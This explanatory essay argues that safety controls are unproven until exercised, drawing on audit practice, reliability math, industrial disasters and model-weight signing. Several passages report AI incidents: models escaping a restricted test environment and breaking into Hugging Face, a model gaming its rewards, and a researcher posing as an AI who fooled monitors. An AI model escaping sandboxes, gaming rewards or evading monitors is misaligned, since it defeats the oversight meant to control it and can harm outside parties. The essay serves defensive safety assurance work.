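# Safety controls that exist on paper but are never exercised

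## What it means to exercise a safeguard

A safeguard, or control, is a measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. Companies that develop advanced AI models publicly describe many of them, including protection for the files that hold a model, sealed environments for dangerous tests, programs that monitor what a model does, procedures for shutting a system down, and channels for reporting incidents. Some of these operate continuously. Others have to work only on certain occasions, which engineers call demands, and until one occurs, nobody can tell by looking whether they would. Exercising a control means running it, in a test or in real use, under conditions where it should act, and recording whether it did. A control that nobody has exercised may work, but its owner has no evidence either way.

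Suppose a company documents that its closed environment for testing an AI model has no internet access. The engineers read the document, tell the model the same thing and start the run without first trying to open a connection from inside to see whether it fails. Skipping that check makes no difference when the network settings are right, but when they are wrong, the document does not show the error. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a real case in which neither the AI developer nor its testing partner knew that an environment had a live connection. Anthropic has since found a fourth incident.

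A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment, which developers keep so that they can return to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview and resumed from an earlier checkpoint, because the model had begun to game its rewards. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators run risky evaluations in a sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment. Each run produces a transcript, a record of what the model wrote and did. A monitor is a program, often another model, that reads transcripts or system activity and flags suspicious behaviour.

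### Five states of a control

A control can be written down, installed, switched on, shown to react to a known bad case, and acted on when it reacts. Each state needs its own evidence, and the usual mistake is to treat evidence for one as evidence for the next.

| State | Evidence that establishes it | For a sandbox without internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Written down | The document, with a date and an owner | The specification rules out any outside connection |
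| Installed | The component, present in the system that people actually use | The configuration contains a blocking rule |
| Switched on | Live settings, read from the running system | The rule is active on the machines that will host this run |
| Shown to react | A record of a known bad case and of the control's response | Someone tried to connect from inside, and the attempt failed |
| Followed by action | A record of what people or systems did next, and how soon | Word of an open connection reached someone who halted the run |

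There is more public evidence that safeguards have been written down than that they have been exercised. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight of them set conditions for halting the development of a model, but the policies do not show whether anyone at the companies could carry out a halt on a given day. California's Senate Bill 53 lists the steps separately, requiring a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its most advanced models.

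A safeguard can be installed but not working, as happened at METR in March 2026 (METR, 2026). One of its researchers had put an app for running AI agents on the public internet behind a Google login, but a flaw in the app silently disabled the login and left the app open for several days. Engineers call such a mechanism fail-open because it admits everyone when it breaks. An intruder stole a key to a model developer's service and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. A review of the app's intended design would have found a login, but opening the page without signing in would probably have exposed the fault at once.

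A monitor's owner can test whether it reacts by giving it a harmless transcript containing staged misbehaviour and checking that it raises a flag. The owner should also record the result for an innocent transcript, since a monitor that flags everything would pass the first test. In a sandbox check, a connection attempt can fail because the tester mistyped the address rather than because the sandbox blocked it, so a careful tester repeats the attempt from a machine with a working connection. Each attempt also covers only one route, whereas Anthropic concluded that validating "all internet access paths" beforehand would have helped. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes testing controls both individually and together, because parts that work individually can still leave a weakness when combined.

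A safeguard's reaction can itself be the protection, as when a filter blocks a request, but a flag helps only if someone reads it and responds adequately. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some flags on faulty training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June 2026 about suspicious activity by AI agents, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation need not stop. The staff did respond to that alert, but whether their response was adequate is a matter of judgement, which makes this state harder to establish than the other four.

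A control can also stop working after it passes a test, because engineers change settings, move systems and replace software. This is why Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify a sandbox's isolation before every evaluation.

### Design and operating effectiveness

Financial auditors, who met this problem long before AI developers did, assess a control's design and its operation separately. A control has design effectiveness if it would do its job when competent people ran it as prescribed, and operating effectiveness if it actually runs as designed. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's US standard for auditing a public company's controls over financial reporting, also requires that whoever performs the control have the authority and competence to do so. An emergency stop that works mechanically would fail that requirement if the engineer on night duty had no permission to use it.

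The standard also ranks kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again oneself. Asking alone is never enough. For the sandbox, these would mean asking an engineer whether the environment is closed, watching the engineer set it up, reading the configuration, and trying to connect. Tests over a longer period count for more than tests over a shorter one, and it ordinarily takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than that it works. One successful connection shows that the sandbox is not closed, while a failed attempt doesn't rule out other routes. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation. That tolerance is more appropriate for invoice checks than for a sandbox, where a single lapse may cause all the harm the control was meant to prevent.

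Prosecutors make nearly the same distinction. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) has them ask whether a company designed its compliance programme well, whether it applies the programme in good faith, and whether the programme works in practice. The question about good faith includes whether the programme has the resources and power to function.

In the technology industry, the distinction appears most often in SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant examines a service company's controls against criteria for security and related matters. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report covers both their design and their operation over a period, often a year. METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) is an example of the first type. The auditor found that the controls on METR's evaluation platform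 were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025 and would give reasonable assurance "if its controls operated effectively", but gave no opinion on whether they did.

The report's scope matters as much as its type. It covers METR's production platform but excludes developer sandboxes and non-production accounts. The app that lost its login in March 2026 ran on a researcher's personal cloud server, which was apparently outside that scope. A Type II report on the same platform would therefore probably not have revealed the fault either.

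In a Type II examination, the auditor looks for instances in which a control was used. For example, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes auditors sampling employees who left during the period and confirming that the company revoked their access. This provides evidence that the control operated, which a written policy on departing staff could not. Companies now also use software to gather evidence for these audits, but KPMG, the accounting firm, warns that such tools may show that a control exists without showing whether it is effective.

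### Failures of other kinds

Several faults that need different repairs can look the same from outside, because in each case a policy described a safeguard and the harm happened anyway.

Sometimes the control is missing, so there is nothing to test. When the intruder was spending METR's credits, METR had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

Other controls have been tested and failed. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a researcher, standing in for an AI model, disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Monitoring the researcher's notes, however, would have exposed the attempt almost immediately. Although the monitors failed, the exercise showed their owner where they are weak.

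A bypassed control is in place and working until an adversary finds a way around it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that its models had escaped a restricted test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Before that run, an ordinary attempt to connect to the internet would have correctly failed. Only a test in which someone actively tried to break out had a chance of finding the flaw.

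A control can also work but not cover the place where the risk arises. OpenAI runs classifiers on its public products to stop dangerous cyber activity, but it deliberately left them off during this evaluation to measure the most its models could do. Anthropic had done the same in its own tests, and says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. Those safeguards might react correctly to thousands of planted tests on the public product and still provide no protection inside the laboratory. This gap may be common. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told journalists that companies often run their newest models internally before safeguards are in place (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Chan said this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but did not name one.

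Unlike these four terms, "unexercised" describes what the owner knows about a control. An unexercised control might be sound, broken, easy to get around, or in the wrong place. It might not even exist, if the document describes something that nobody built. The owner finds out which by exercising it.

### Hard cases

Ordinary use exercises a safeguard only under ordinary conditions. Every journey shows that a car's brakes basically work, and a driver notices quickly when they weaken, but a year of gentle stops in town is little evidence of how they would perform in a full stop on ice. Similarly, staff who sign in every morning confirm that a login page admits authorised people, but not that it would reject anyone else. A claim that someone has exercised a control is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the bad case tested, the configuration and the date.

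A full test of a fuse or an airbag uses it up. Manufacturers therefore have to test others of the same kind and infer how the one in the car would perform, which is reliable only to the extent that they share materials, age and installation. This inference is easier for software because copies of a program are identical, but each installation has its own settings, which makes it harder. A procedure for permanently deleting every copy of a model's weights would present a similar problem, since a full test would destroy the weights. A company could rehearse the procedure on an unimportant model, but would still have to check separately that its list of copies of the important one was complete.

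An emergency stop that nobody has needed is unexercised under the definition above, however many quiet years have passed. Auditors often meet controls that had no occasion to operate. minware's *SOC 2 Type II Report* (2025) covers a full year at a company that sells software analytics. Its auditors state that the controls under one criterion, which concerns the disposal of equipment, "did not operate" because no occasion arose, so the auditors did not test them. Spieler, in *Attestation of non-occurrence*, a help page from the compliance-software firm Strike Graph, assures customers that such a gap is not a control failure and does not count against the report's conclusion. That is fair to a company that had no equipment to discard, but it means that a report can be clean without any evidence that an emergency stop works. The stop needs a drill, a rehearsal in which people carry out the procedure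 as far as is safe.

The most misleading case is a control that runs every day but has never encountered anything it should catch. Suppose a monitor checks ten thousand transcripts a night and has yet to raise a flag. An auditor who samples twenty nights and finds that it ran on all of them has shown only that it was switched on. If every transcript was innocent, a working monitor would have raised no flags, but neither would one that cannot recognise misbehaviour, so the lack of flags is no evidence that the monitor works. Planting one transcript that contains misbehaviour and checking whether the monitor flags it would be more informative than another year without flags.

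## Failures that stay hidden until a safeguard is needed

When a pump that runs all day breaks down, the flow stops and someone notices. A relief valve that has stood closed for three years can seize without any visible change, and the fault goes unnoticed until the pressure rises or a technician tests the valve. Safety engineers call this a hidden failure, and they use periodic proof tests to find such faults. The main international standards are IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, which adapts it to process plants such as refineries. Both require routine proof testing of systems that must cut a risk by more than a factor of ten, according to Wood's *What is Good Practice for the Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*.

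Engineers rate a standby control by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will fail when needed. For a given rate of hidden faults, that probability depends mostly on how often someone tests the control.

### The time between tests

Suppose that hidden faults arise at a constant average rate of λ per year, and that each proof test finds every fault and leaves the control working. The chance that a fault has appeared t years after a test is then 1 − e^(−λt), which starts at zero and climbs until the next test. A demand may come at any moment in the interval T between tests, so the figure that matters is the average over the interval:

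(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, e^(−λT) is close to 1 − λT + (λT)²/2, and the whole expression simplifies to about λT/2. The factor of one half appears because a fault that arises between two tests does so midway on average, disabling the control for half the interval. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses this approximation and limits it to controls that face at most one demand a year and at most two demands for every proof test.

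Take λ = 0.2 a year, or one hidden fault every five years on average.

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand | Probability just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| One year | 9% | 18% |
| Five years | 37% | 63% |

The equipment is identical in all three rows. An owner who wanted it to fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred would have to test it about every five weeks. (For the five-year interval the short form gives 50%, which is too high, because λT is no longer small.)

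The last row also understates how likely a control that has never been tested is to be broken, because it assumes the control worked on its first day. If there is a 10% chance that the installer left it broken, the five-year average rises from 37% to 43%.

### Tests that miss faults

Real tests do not find everything. In a paper on two-channel safety systems, Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption that they do overly optimistic for many applications, because provoking a real upset in a plant is often infeasible or even dangerous. If a test can find only a share C of the faults, the rest accumulate over the control's whole service life L. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), from a maker of industrial control systems, gives the average as the sum of two parts:

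½ · C · λ · T + ½ · (1 − C) · λ · L

Suppose λ = 0.2, yearly tests find 90% of faults, and the service life is ten years. The chance that the safeguard fails when needed is then 19%, of which 9 percentage points come from faults the test can find and 10 from the faults it misses. Monthly tests lower the total to about 11%, but testing more often cannot bring it below 10% without a better test.

Technicians at a refinery in Texas City tested a high-level alarm every six months by pushing its float up with a metal rod, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014). This set off the alarm even if liquid could not have lifted the float. The float had a defect, and in 2005, when hydrocarbons overfilled the equipment and exploded, the alarm did not sound. The manufacturer's own test, raising the liquid, would have checked the float as well.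 Similarly, sending a sample alert straight to an engineer's phone would check the phone but not the AI monitor.

### Duplicate controls

A common remedy for unreliable controls is to install two, either of which is enough. If their faults are independent, the probability that both have failed is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. With λ = 0.2 and monthly tests, the pair would fail on about one demand in 10,800, compared with one in 120 for a single control.

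That figure no longer holds if some faults disable both controls at once, as when two monitors read the same log and the log stops. Engineers write β for the share of faults that have a common cause, and add ½ · β · λ · T to account for them. If β is 10%, the pair fails on about one demand in 1,100, roughly ten times as often as it would without common causes. Yokogawa includes this term in its formula for paired controls. The spreadsheets that accompany *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), from an industry group called the 61508 Association, also allow for incomplete tests and for testing duplicate units at different times.

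These formulas assume that the owner tests each control separately. A test of both controls together passes if either one works, so one can stay broken for years without anyone noticing.

### Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had duplicate emergency controls, and both had hidden faults. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico reached the rig and exploded, killing 11 people and injuring 17. A blowout preventer, a stack of devices for sealing the well, stood on the seabed. If the rig lost contact with it, an automatic system called the deadman was supposed to close the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the drill pipe and seal the hole. Either of two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could trigger the ram without the other.

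CSB concluded that faulty wiring in the blue pod had drained a 27-volt battery before the accident, leaving that pod inoperable. In the yellow pod, someone had miswired a solenoid valve, an electrically operated valve with two coils for redundancy. The miswiring made the coils work against each other, so the valve would have stayed shut with both powered. But a battery in the yellow pod had probably run down too, which left one coil without power and allowed the other to open the valve. CSB wrote that the two failures "fortuitously cancelled each other out".

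In CSB's account, the ram did close, but the pipe had buckled off-centre and the blades only partly cut it, so the well stayed open. The wiring faults therefore probably did not cause the blowout preventer to fail that night. Earlier investigators were unsure whether the deadman had fired, and CSB presents its account as the most likely one. The case is strong evidence that serious faults can go unnoticed in a critical safeguard, but much weaker evidence that a wiring test would have prevented the disaster.

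Every week the crew tested the parts needed for daily drilling, but neither US regulations nor recommended industry practice required testing the deadman. A 2003 study for the regulator had warned that if the deadman's sensors, batteries or electronics broke, "the only (and first) indication of unavailability is failure to operate when needed".

Some tests would have missed the faults anyway. The miswired valve opened when a technician powered either coil alone, and stayed shut only when both had power. The manufacturer and the rig's owner, Transocean, had written procedures that included the two-coil check, but CSB found no record that anyone had performed it on this valve. Examiners discovered the failed battery in the yellow pod only when they tested it under a realistic load. After the accident, regulators began to require a test of the deadman as a whole. CSB objected that a blowout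 preventer with the same faults could pass, because one working pod is enough to complete the sequence. The manufacturer's factory procedure, which tests each of the four electronic modules separately, would have caught the faults.

### Buncefield

At the Buncefield oil depot in England, people tested the safeguard but left it disabled when they finished. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the causes, describes two protections on Tank 912: a gauge that displayed the fuel level and set off alarms, and an independent high-level switch that should have stopped the filling automatically. Early on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while the tank was filling, and the switch did not react. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded. Over 40 people were injured, though nobody died, and the fire lasted five days.

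The switch had a test lever. Raising it simulated a full tank, and keeping it horizontal allowed normal operation. Lowering it was useful only on tanks where the switch had to detect a low level, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the firm that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering and left it off. After periodic tests, technicians left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

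The original switches from the early 1980s could not be checked, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The new switch, installed in July 2004, could be tested, but its lever introduced another way to fail. In the formula, if a test has a chance q of leaving the control disabled until the next test, q adds to the average probability of failure, however short the interval between tests. At q = 5%, even daily testing could not bring the total below 5%. A proof test therefore has to end with a check that the control is back in service.

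The other protections were less reliable than the staff believed. The gauge had stuck 14 times in little more than three months. The faulty gauge and the disabled switch each made the site more dependent on the other device, but managers did not look at the two together. The control-room screen also displayed a red emergency stop button that had never been connected. Several supervisors did not know this, and the maintenance contractor never tested the button. Auditors checked whether the site had systems in place, but not whether people used them or whether they worked.

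### Why software controls fail

Software safeguards fail mostly because something around them changes. A certificate expires, a team moves a service to another network, an update alters the format of a log, or a new AI model behaves in ways that its monitor was not built to recognise. Unlike a valve, which can corrode while idle, a program does not wear out, and without such changes it will generally treat the same input next year as it does today.

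For such a control, λ is the number of relevant changes in a year multiplied by the chance that one of them silently disables it. Fifty changes a year with a 0.4% chance each give λ = 0.2, the same rate as in the example above. But changes cluster around model releases and moves to new machines, so the rate is not constant, and an estimate from a quiet year may be far too low for a busy one. Testing after each relevant change therefore makes more sense than testing only on a fixed schedule.

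Initial faults also matter more in software. A program that was wrong when engineers installed it stays wrong, and waiting will not reveal the mistake unless the safeguard is needed.

### What passed tests prove

If a control has probability p of failing each independent test, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)^n. After n passes and no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. This is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. So 300 passes without a failure support a claim that the control fails on at most about 1% of demands, while 30 passes support a limit of about 10%.

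Statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, credits it to papers from 1981 and 1983 and describes it as very accurate for large n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, by Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), was addressed to surgeons who reported series of operations without complications, and recommended the rule for n above 30. For smaller n, the exact formula is better. It gives a bound of 26% after ten passes and 95% after one.

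The Deepwater Horizon's shear ram is an example with n = 1. In June 2003 it cut a pipe of a size that the manufacturer had said it could not cut. The CSB accepts that the ram could sometimes cut such pipe, but says that this event does not establish reliability. By the formula, one success excludes only failure rates above 95%.

A safeguard that has never been exercised (n = 0) is certain to have a clean record whatever its probability of failure p, even if p is 1. Its clean record therefore doesn't rule out any failure rate.

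The rule works only if the tests resemble real demands and are independent of one another. Running the same transcript through the same unchanged filter 300 times counts as one test. Demands from an adversary are harder still to test for, because an adversary searches for the one case a monitor misses instead of drawing cases at random, and 300 passes on typical cases provide little evidence about that case. The bound can also be too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds makes the result even more conservative, so multiplying the 95% bounds for two controls does not give a 95% bound for the pair.

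The same arithmetic applies to λ. If checks show that a control has worked for t years without a hidden fault, the 95% upper bound on λ is about 3/t. For an untested control, λ is a guess, because no one knows whether it has had hidden faults. Supporting the example's figure of 0.2 a year takes 15 years of checked, fault-free operation, on one device or spread over several comparable ones.

### Should an unexercised control count?

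A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. A control gets credit in a safety case when the argument relies on it to lower the risk. There is an argument that a control deserves no credit if it is never exercised.

1. A safety case may count on a control only as far as evidence limits its probability of failure on demand.
2. A standby control may have hidden faults, which date from its installation or from later changes.
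3. A written description, an installed component and a quiet record would look the same with or without such a fault, so they set no limit.
4. Passed tests would set a limit, but nobody has tested this control.
5. No other evidence sets one.
6. The safety case must therefore allow for the possibility that the control fails every time, which means giving it no credit.

Existing practice comes close to the first premise. HSE's *Discipline guidance* for assessing safety reports from hazardous sites in Britain asks for the proof test frequency of safety systems, how the operator derived it, and a justification if it departs from the standards. A Norwegian guideline requires most functions of a blowout preventer to fail on fewer than one demand in a hundred, and CSB says a company claiming this level must continuously verify and document the equipment's reliability. Neither document says outright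 that an untested control counts for nothing.

One could object that the first premise asks for a bound when a best estimate might do. An engineer who has seen many such switches may reasonably expect this one to work nine times in ten, and entering zero would ignore that experience. Winkler and colleagues favour using such prior information when there are no failures to count. Whether a best estimate is enough depends on the decision. It is the right basis for choosing which of two controls to repair first. But when a company asks others to accept a serious hazard because a control will contain it, the company bears the burden of proof, and without tests its estimate is only its prior belief. Someone who started by treating every failure rate as equally likely would expect the control to fail half the time.

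The fifth premise is the weakest, because design analysis and formal proof are evidence too. A mathematical proof that a program blocks every connection outside an approved list can cover more cases than any number of trials. But it does not show that the program is running on the right machine with the right list. On the Deepwater Horizon, the manufacturer's drawings were correct, but the wiring did not match them. Analysis can also find faults that a routine test would miss. Modelling after the accident showed that the ram could not cut an off-centre pipe, which no test of the wiring would have revealed. A proof together with a check of the installation can therefore justify substantial confidence in a control, even if nobody has tested it under full emergency conditions.

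Tests of similar devices can also be evidence that a safeguard works. If a company picks 300 of its thousand identical installations at random and all of them work, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate of the others as well. The inference fails when a fault is specific to one installation and the sample did not come from installations like it. Tests of correctly wired valves were no evidence about the one that someone had miswired, and tests of a Buncefield switch with its padlock in place were no evidence about a switch without one. Factory type tests provide evidence against design faults, but each site still needs to be checked for mistakes made there.

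So a control gets no credit by default. It gains as much as the available evidence supports, whether or not that evidence comes from exercising it.

### When testing does harm

Testing can damage a control. Shearing pipe, for example, can damage the blades of a blowout preventer, so the industry does not regularly test that function. Many tests also take the control out of service. If a control fails at a rate of λ per year and is tested every T years, and each test takes it out of service for d years, its average probability of failure is about λT/2 + d/T. This is lowest when T = √(2d/λ). With λ = 0.2 and one day out of service per test, the best interval is about two months, which gives an average of 3.3%. Monthly testing would raise the average to 4.1% because the control would be out of service too often, and yearly testing would raise it to about 10%. If the owner can suspend the dangerous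 activity during the test, the outage matters much less and more frequent testing is worthwhile.

Testing a safeguard can cause an accident. The designers of the Chernobyl nuclear plant planned for the spinning turbine to keep the emergency cooling pumps running as it slowed down if the plant lost all power. Nobody had tested this at Unit 4 when it entered service in December 1983, according to a Soviet commission whose report appears in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). A trial at Unit 3 in 1982 had shown that the turbine could not supply suitable current for long enough, and engineers tested modified equipment in 1984 and 1985. On 26 April 1986, the Unit 4 reactor was destroyed during another test.

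The operators failed to reach the planned power of 700 megawatts and ran the test at about 200, changing the procedure on the spot. They had also withdrawn almost all the control rods. Because of a design fault, rods entering the core from that position could at first increase the reaction, so the emergency shutdown probably helped destroy the reactor. Staff at another plant, Ignalina, had discovered the fault in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. The IAEA's expert group later put more weight on the design than it had in 1986, but still called the unapproved changes to the test procedure reprehensible.

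Chernobyl shows that a proof test can be more dangerous than leaving a safeguard untested for another day. But the danger of testing the turbine safeguard was not evidence that it worked, and so gave no reason to rely on it in the meantime. The Soviet commission held that plants should run such tests before commercial operation, when they do not yet depend on the result. The IAEA's experts added that if a test departs from its plan, those running it should stop until they have properly evaluated any change. Where even a careful test would be too dangerous, the operator has to rely on partial tests and analysis, or show that the plant is safe enough without the safeguard.

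## Hashes and signatures on model weights

Checking a model's files is much safer than testing a reactor's emergency cooling. Comparing hashes damages nothing, so neither danger nor wear would explain why people skip the check. It usually takes minutes at most, and anyone who has the files can repeat it at any time.

A hash published beside a model file helps someone check whether the file is intact. A signature also identifies who made the file, but neither is evidence of which model a service is running.

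### How the check works

A hash function such as SHA-256 splits a file into small blocks and processes them in order, combining each block with the result of the one before. The final result is the hash, usually written as 64 characters. The publisher computes and posts the hash, and a user who downloads the file computes it again and compares the two. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and the chance that a random error leaves it unchanged is about 1 in 2^256. The comparison is therefore a proof test for altered files with almost perfect coverage, as long as someone runs it and has the right hash to compare with.

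A model usually consists of many files, including weights split into several parts and the settings needed to load them. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends listing the hash of every file in one manifest and signing the manifest. If the publisher signed each file separately, a user could combine validly signed files that do not belong together.

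The signature is necessary because an intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash next to it too. The publisher signs with a private key that nobody else has. The user first has to decide whose signature to accept, since a valid signature from a stranger proves only that the stranger signed the file. The user then checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hash of each file, and compares it with the manifest.

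A signature can reveal changes made to a model after signing, but it does not show that the model was sound when it was signed. CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with the weights between the end of training and publication. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company signs its models just before publishing them. Those signatures therefore cannot reveal earlier tampering.

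Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) includes a small test of signature verification. The reader signs a model, confirms that verification succeeds, deletes a configuration file and runs verification again. The second run reports a mismatch, which shows that the check detects a missing file. A fuller test would also change one byte of the weights and present a valid signature from the wrong person.

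### When to run it

A check can detect only changes made before it runs. Google lists three occasions for verifying a signature: when someone uploads a model to a hub (a site for sharing models), when a team selects it for deployment, and when another training run starts from it. CoSAI wants users to verify right after download and ideally again just before loading the model from disk into memory.

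The second check matters because files can change on the user's own machines. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, describe an attacker replacing files in a local cache, so that later loads use the altered copy while the original on the hub stays clean. Insiders can also tamper with models. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, and argue that models should be checked, ideally before every use.

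Even then, a server's main processor typically hashes the file and then passes the data to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, and someone with enough access could alter the data in the short time between. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose preventing this by computing the hash on the GPU itself. Gan and Ghodsi built a system that does this and measured it running up to 269 times as fast as their baseline on an ordinary processor.

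Both papers cite slow hashing as a reason people skip the check. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 0.25 GB a second. At that speed, hashing a version of Llama 3.1 that NVIDIA's catalogue lists at 131.43 GB would take about nine minutes. Spoczynski and Melara similarly say a 100 GB model takes several minutes.

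Well-optimised software is much faster. A 16-core server processor can compute SHA-256 at about 1.6 GB a second on each core, or 26 GB a second on all of them. Hashing the same model would take 81 seconds on one core and about five seconds on sixteen. Using all sixteen requires splitting the work into separate hashes, because SHA-256 has to process the blocks of a single file in order. This is one reason manifests list a hash for each file, or for portions of very large files.

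At these hashing speeds, storage is often the bottleneck. Reading 131 GB at 2 GB a second takes 66 seconds, but the server has to read the file anyway to load the model, and it can hash the data as it arrives. Hashing would take about 13 minutes of one core's time a day on a server that loaded the model ten times. The delay could matter to a service that has to start new servers within seconds, but for most others it is a weak reason never to check the weights.

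### Signed models

In April 2025 Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer released version 1.0 of a free library for signing models, as part of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The accompanying specification, which OpenSSF (2025) described that June, puts the signature in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to modify the model. It works with company certificates, plain keys or "keyless" signing, in which a service called Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's login and records the event in a public log.

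NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM publishes signatures for its Granite models but still labels the feature experimental. For both companies' models, checking the signature is a separate step for the user, who has to install a program, obtain the signature and run a command. IBM's command also includes the expected signer's identity.

NVIDIA's catalogue marks such models with a "Signed" badge. The badge indicates that a signature exists, but the copy on a user's disk could still differ from the one NVIDIA signed. NVIDIA also instructs users to fetch the certificate from the catalogue's own servers. A user who fetches it again for every check would depend on those servers for both the model and the certificate used to check it. A certificate saved earlier, or confirmed through another source, would still reveal if the model were later swapped.

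Signing is likely to become more automatic. OpenSSF describes a prototype with Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models during upload without extra work by the uploader. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* suggests that hubs could also verify signatures when models are uploaded. But automatic signing alone could increase the number of signed models without any users checking the signatures.

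No one appears to have published a measurement of how often anyone verifies a model's signature. NVIDIA reports what it signs, and CoSAI presents this as a success story without reporting how often the signatures are checked. NVIDIA could probably get a rough upper limit by counting signature downloads, because users download the signature with a separate command. If far fewer people downloaded signatures than models, most model downloads would have gone unverified.

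### The record in ordinary software

Ordinary software has a longer record with signatures than model weights do, and the usage figures are discouraging. Docker, which distributes programs in packages called container images, introduced a feature called Content Trust in 2015 that let users verify who had published an image and whether it was intact. Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of image downloads from its public registry used the feature.

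This is a rare figure for checking signatures rather than making them. A shortage of signatures cannot fully explain why it is so low, since Docker had signed its own widely used Official Images. A likelier reason is that the feature was off by default. In the terms used earlier, the control was installed but not switched on. The figure is limited because it dates from the end of the feature's life, after use had declined, and leaves out people who verify images with newer tools.

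When certificates for Docker's Official Images began to expire in August 2025, downloads started to fail, but only for the few users who had signature verification turned on. Docker's workaround was to turn verification off. In 2026 Docker recommended replacements and scheduled four outages of about four hours each, in July and August, ahead of the old service's final shutdown on 8 December. The outages were an exercise meant to reveal automated systems that still relied on the service while their owners had time to fix them.

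For years, the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, let authors upload signatures made with PGP, an older signing system. An audit in May 2023 examined about 50,000 signatures from the previous three years, made with 1,069 keys. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) reported that only 36% of the keys allowed meaningful verification. About 30% were not on the major public servers where a user would look for them. Even if the usable keys had made every signature, those signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period.

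PyPI then removed the feature. Uploads that included signatures still succeeded, but PyPI silently ignored the signatures. An author who missed the announcement could therefore keep signing for years, believing the signatures protected someone.

Few people had been in a position to notice bad signatures. *PyPI and GPG Signatures* (Warsaw, 2016) quotes an email in which Stufft reported knowing of only one tool that verified them, a program used by the Debian project. Stufft added that when a check failed, it was not unusual for Debian's maintainers to disable checking for that package or accept the new key blindly. This is one well-placed administrator's testimony rather than a count. A participant in the discussion thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* objected that some authors had avoided the feature because PyPI's administrators kept signalling that they would drop it. Low use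 was therefore partly a result of the expected removal as well as a reason for it.

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured how much people sign and whether the signatures are valid. Their results for 2023 were:

| Registry | What people sign | Share signed | Share of signatures valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Files in a package | 97.1% | 72.9% |
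| Docker Hub | Versions of an image | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | Files in a package | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (AI models) | Changes to a repository | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central is the only one of the four registries studied that requires signatures. All of Docker's signatures were valid because its tools prevent users from uploading a bad one. News of major attacks and new government standards had no visible effect on signing in any of the registries. On Hugging Face, a signature covers one set of changes rather than the whole model, and only 296 of about 1,240 signatures were valid.

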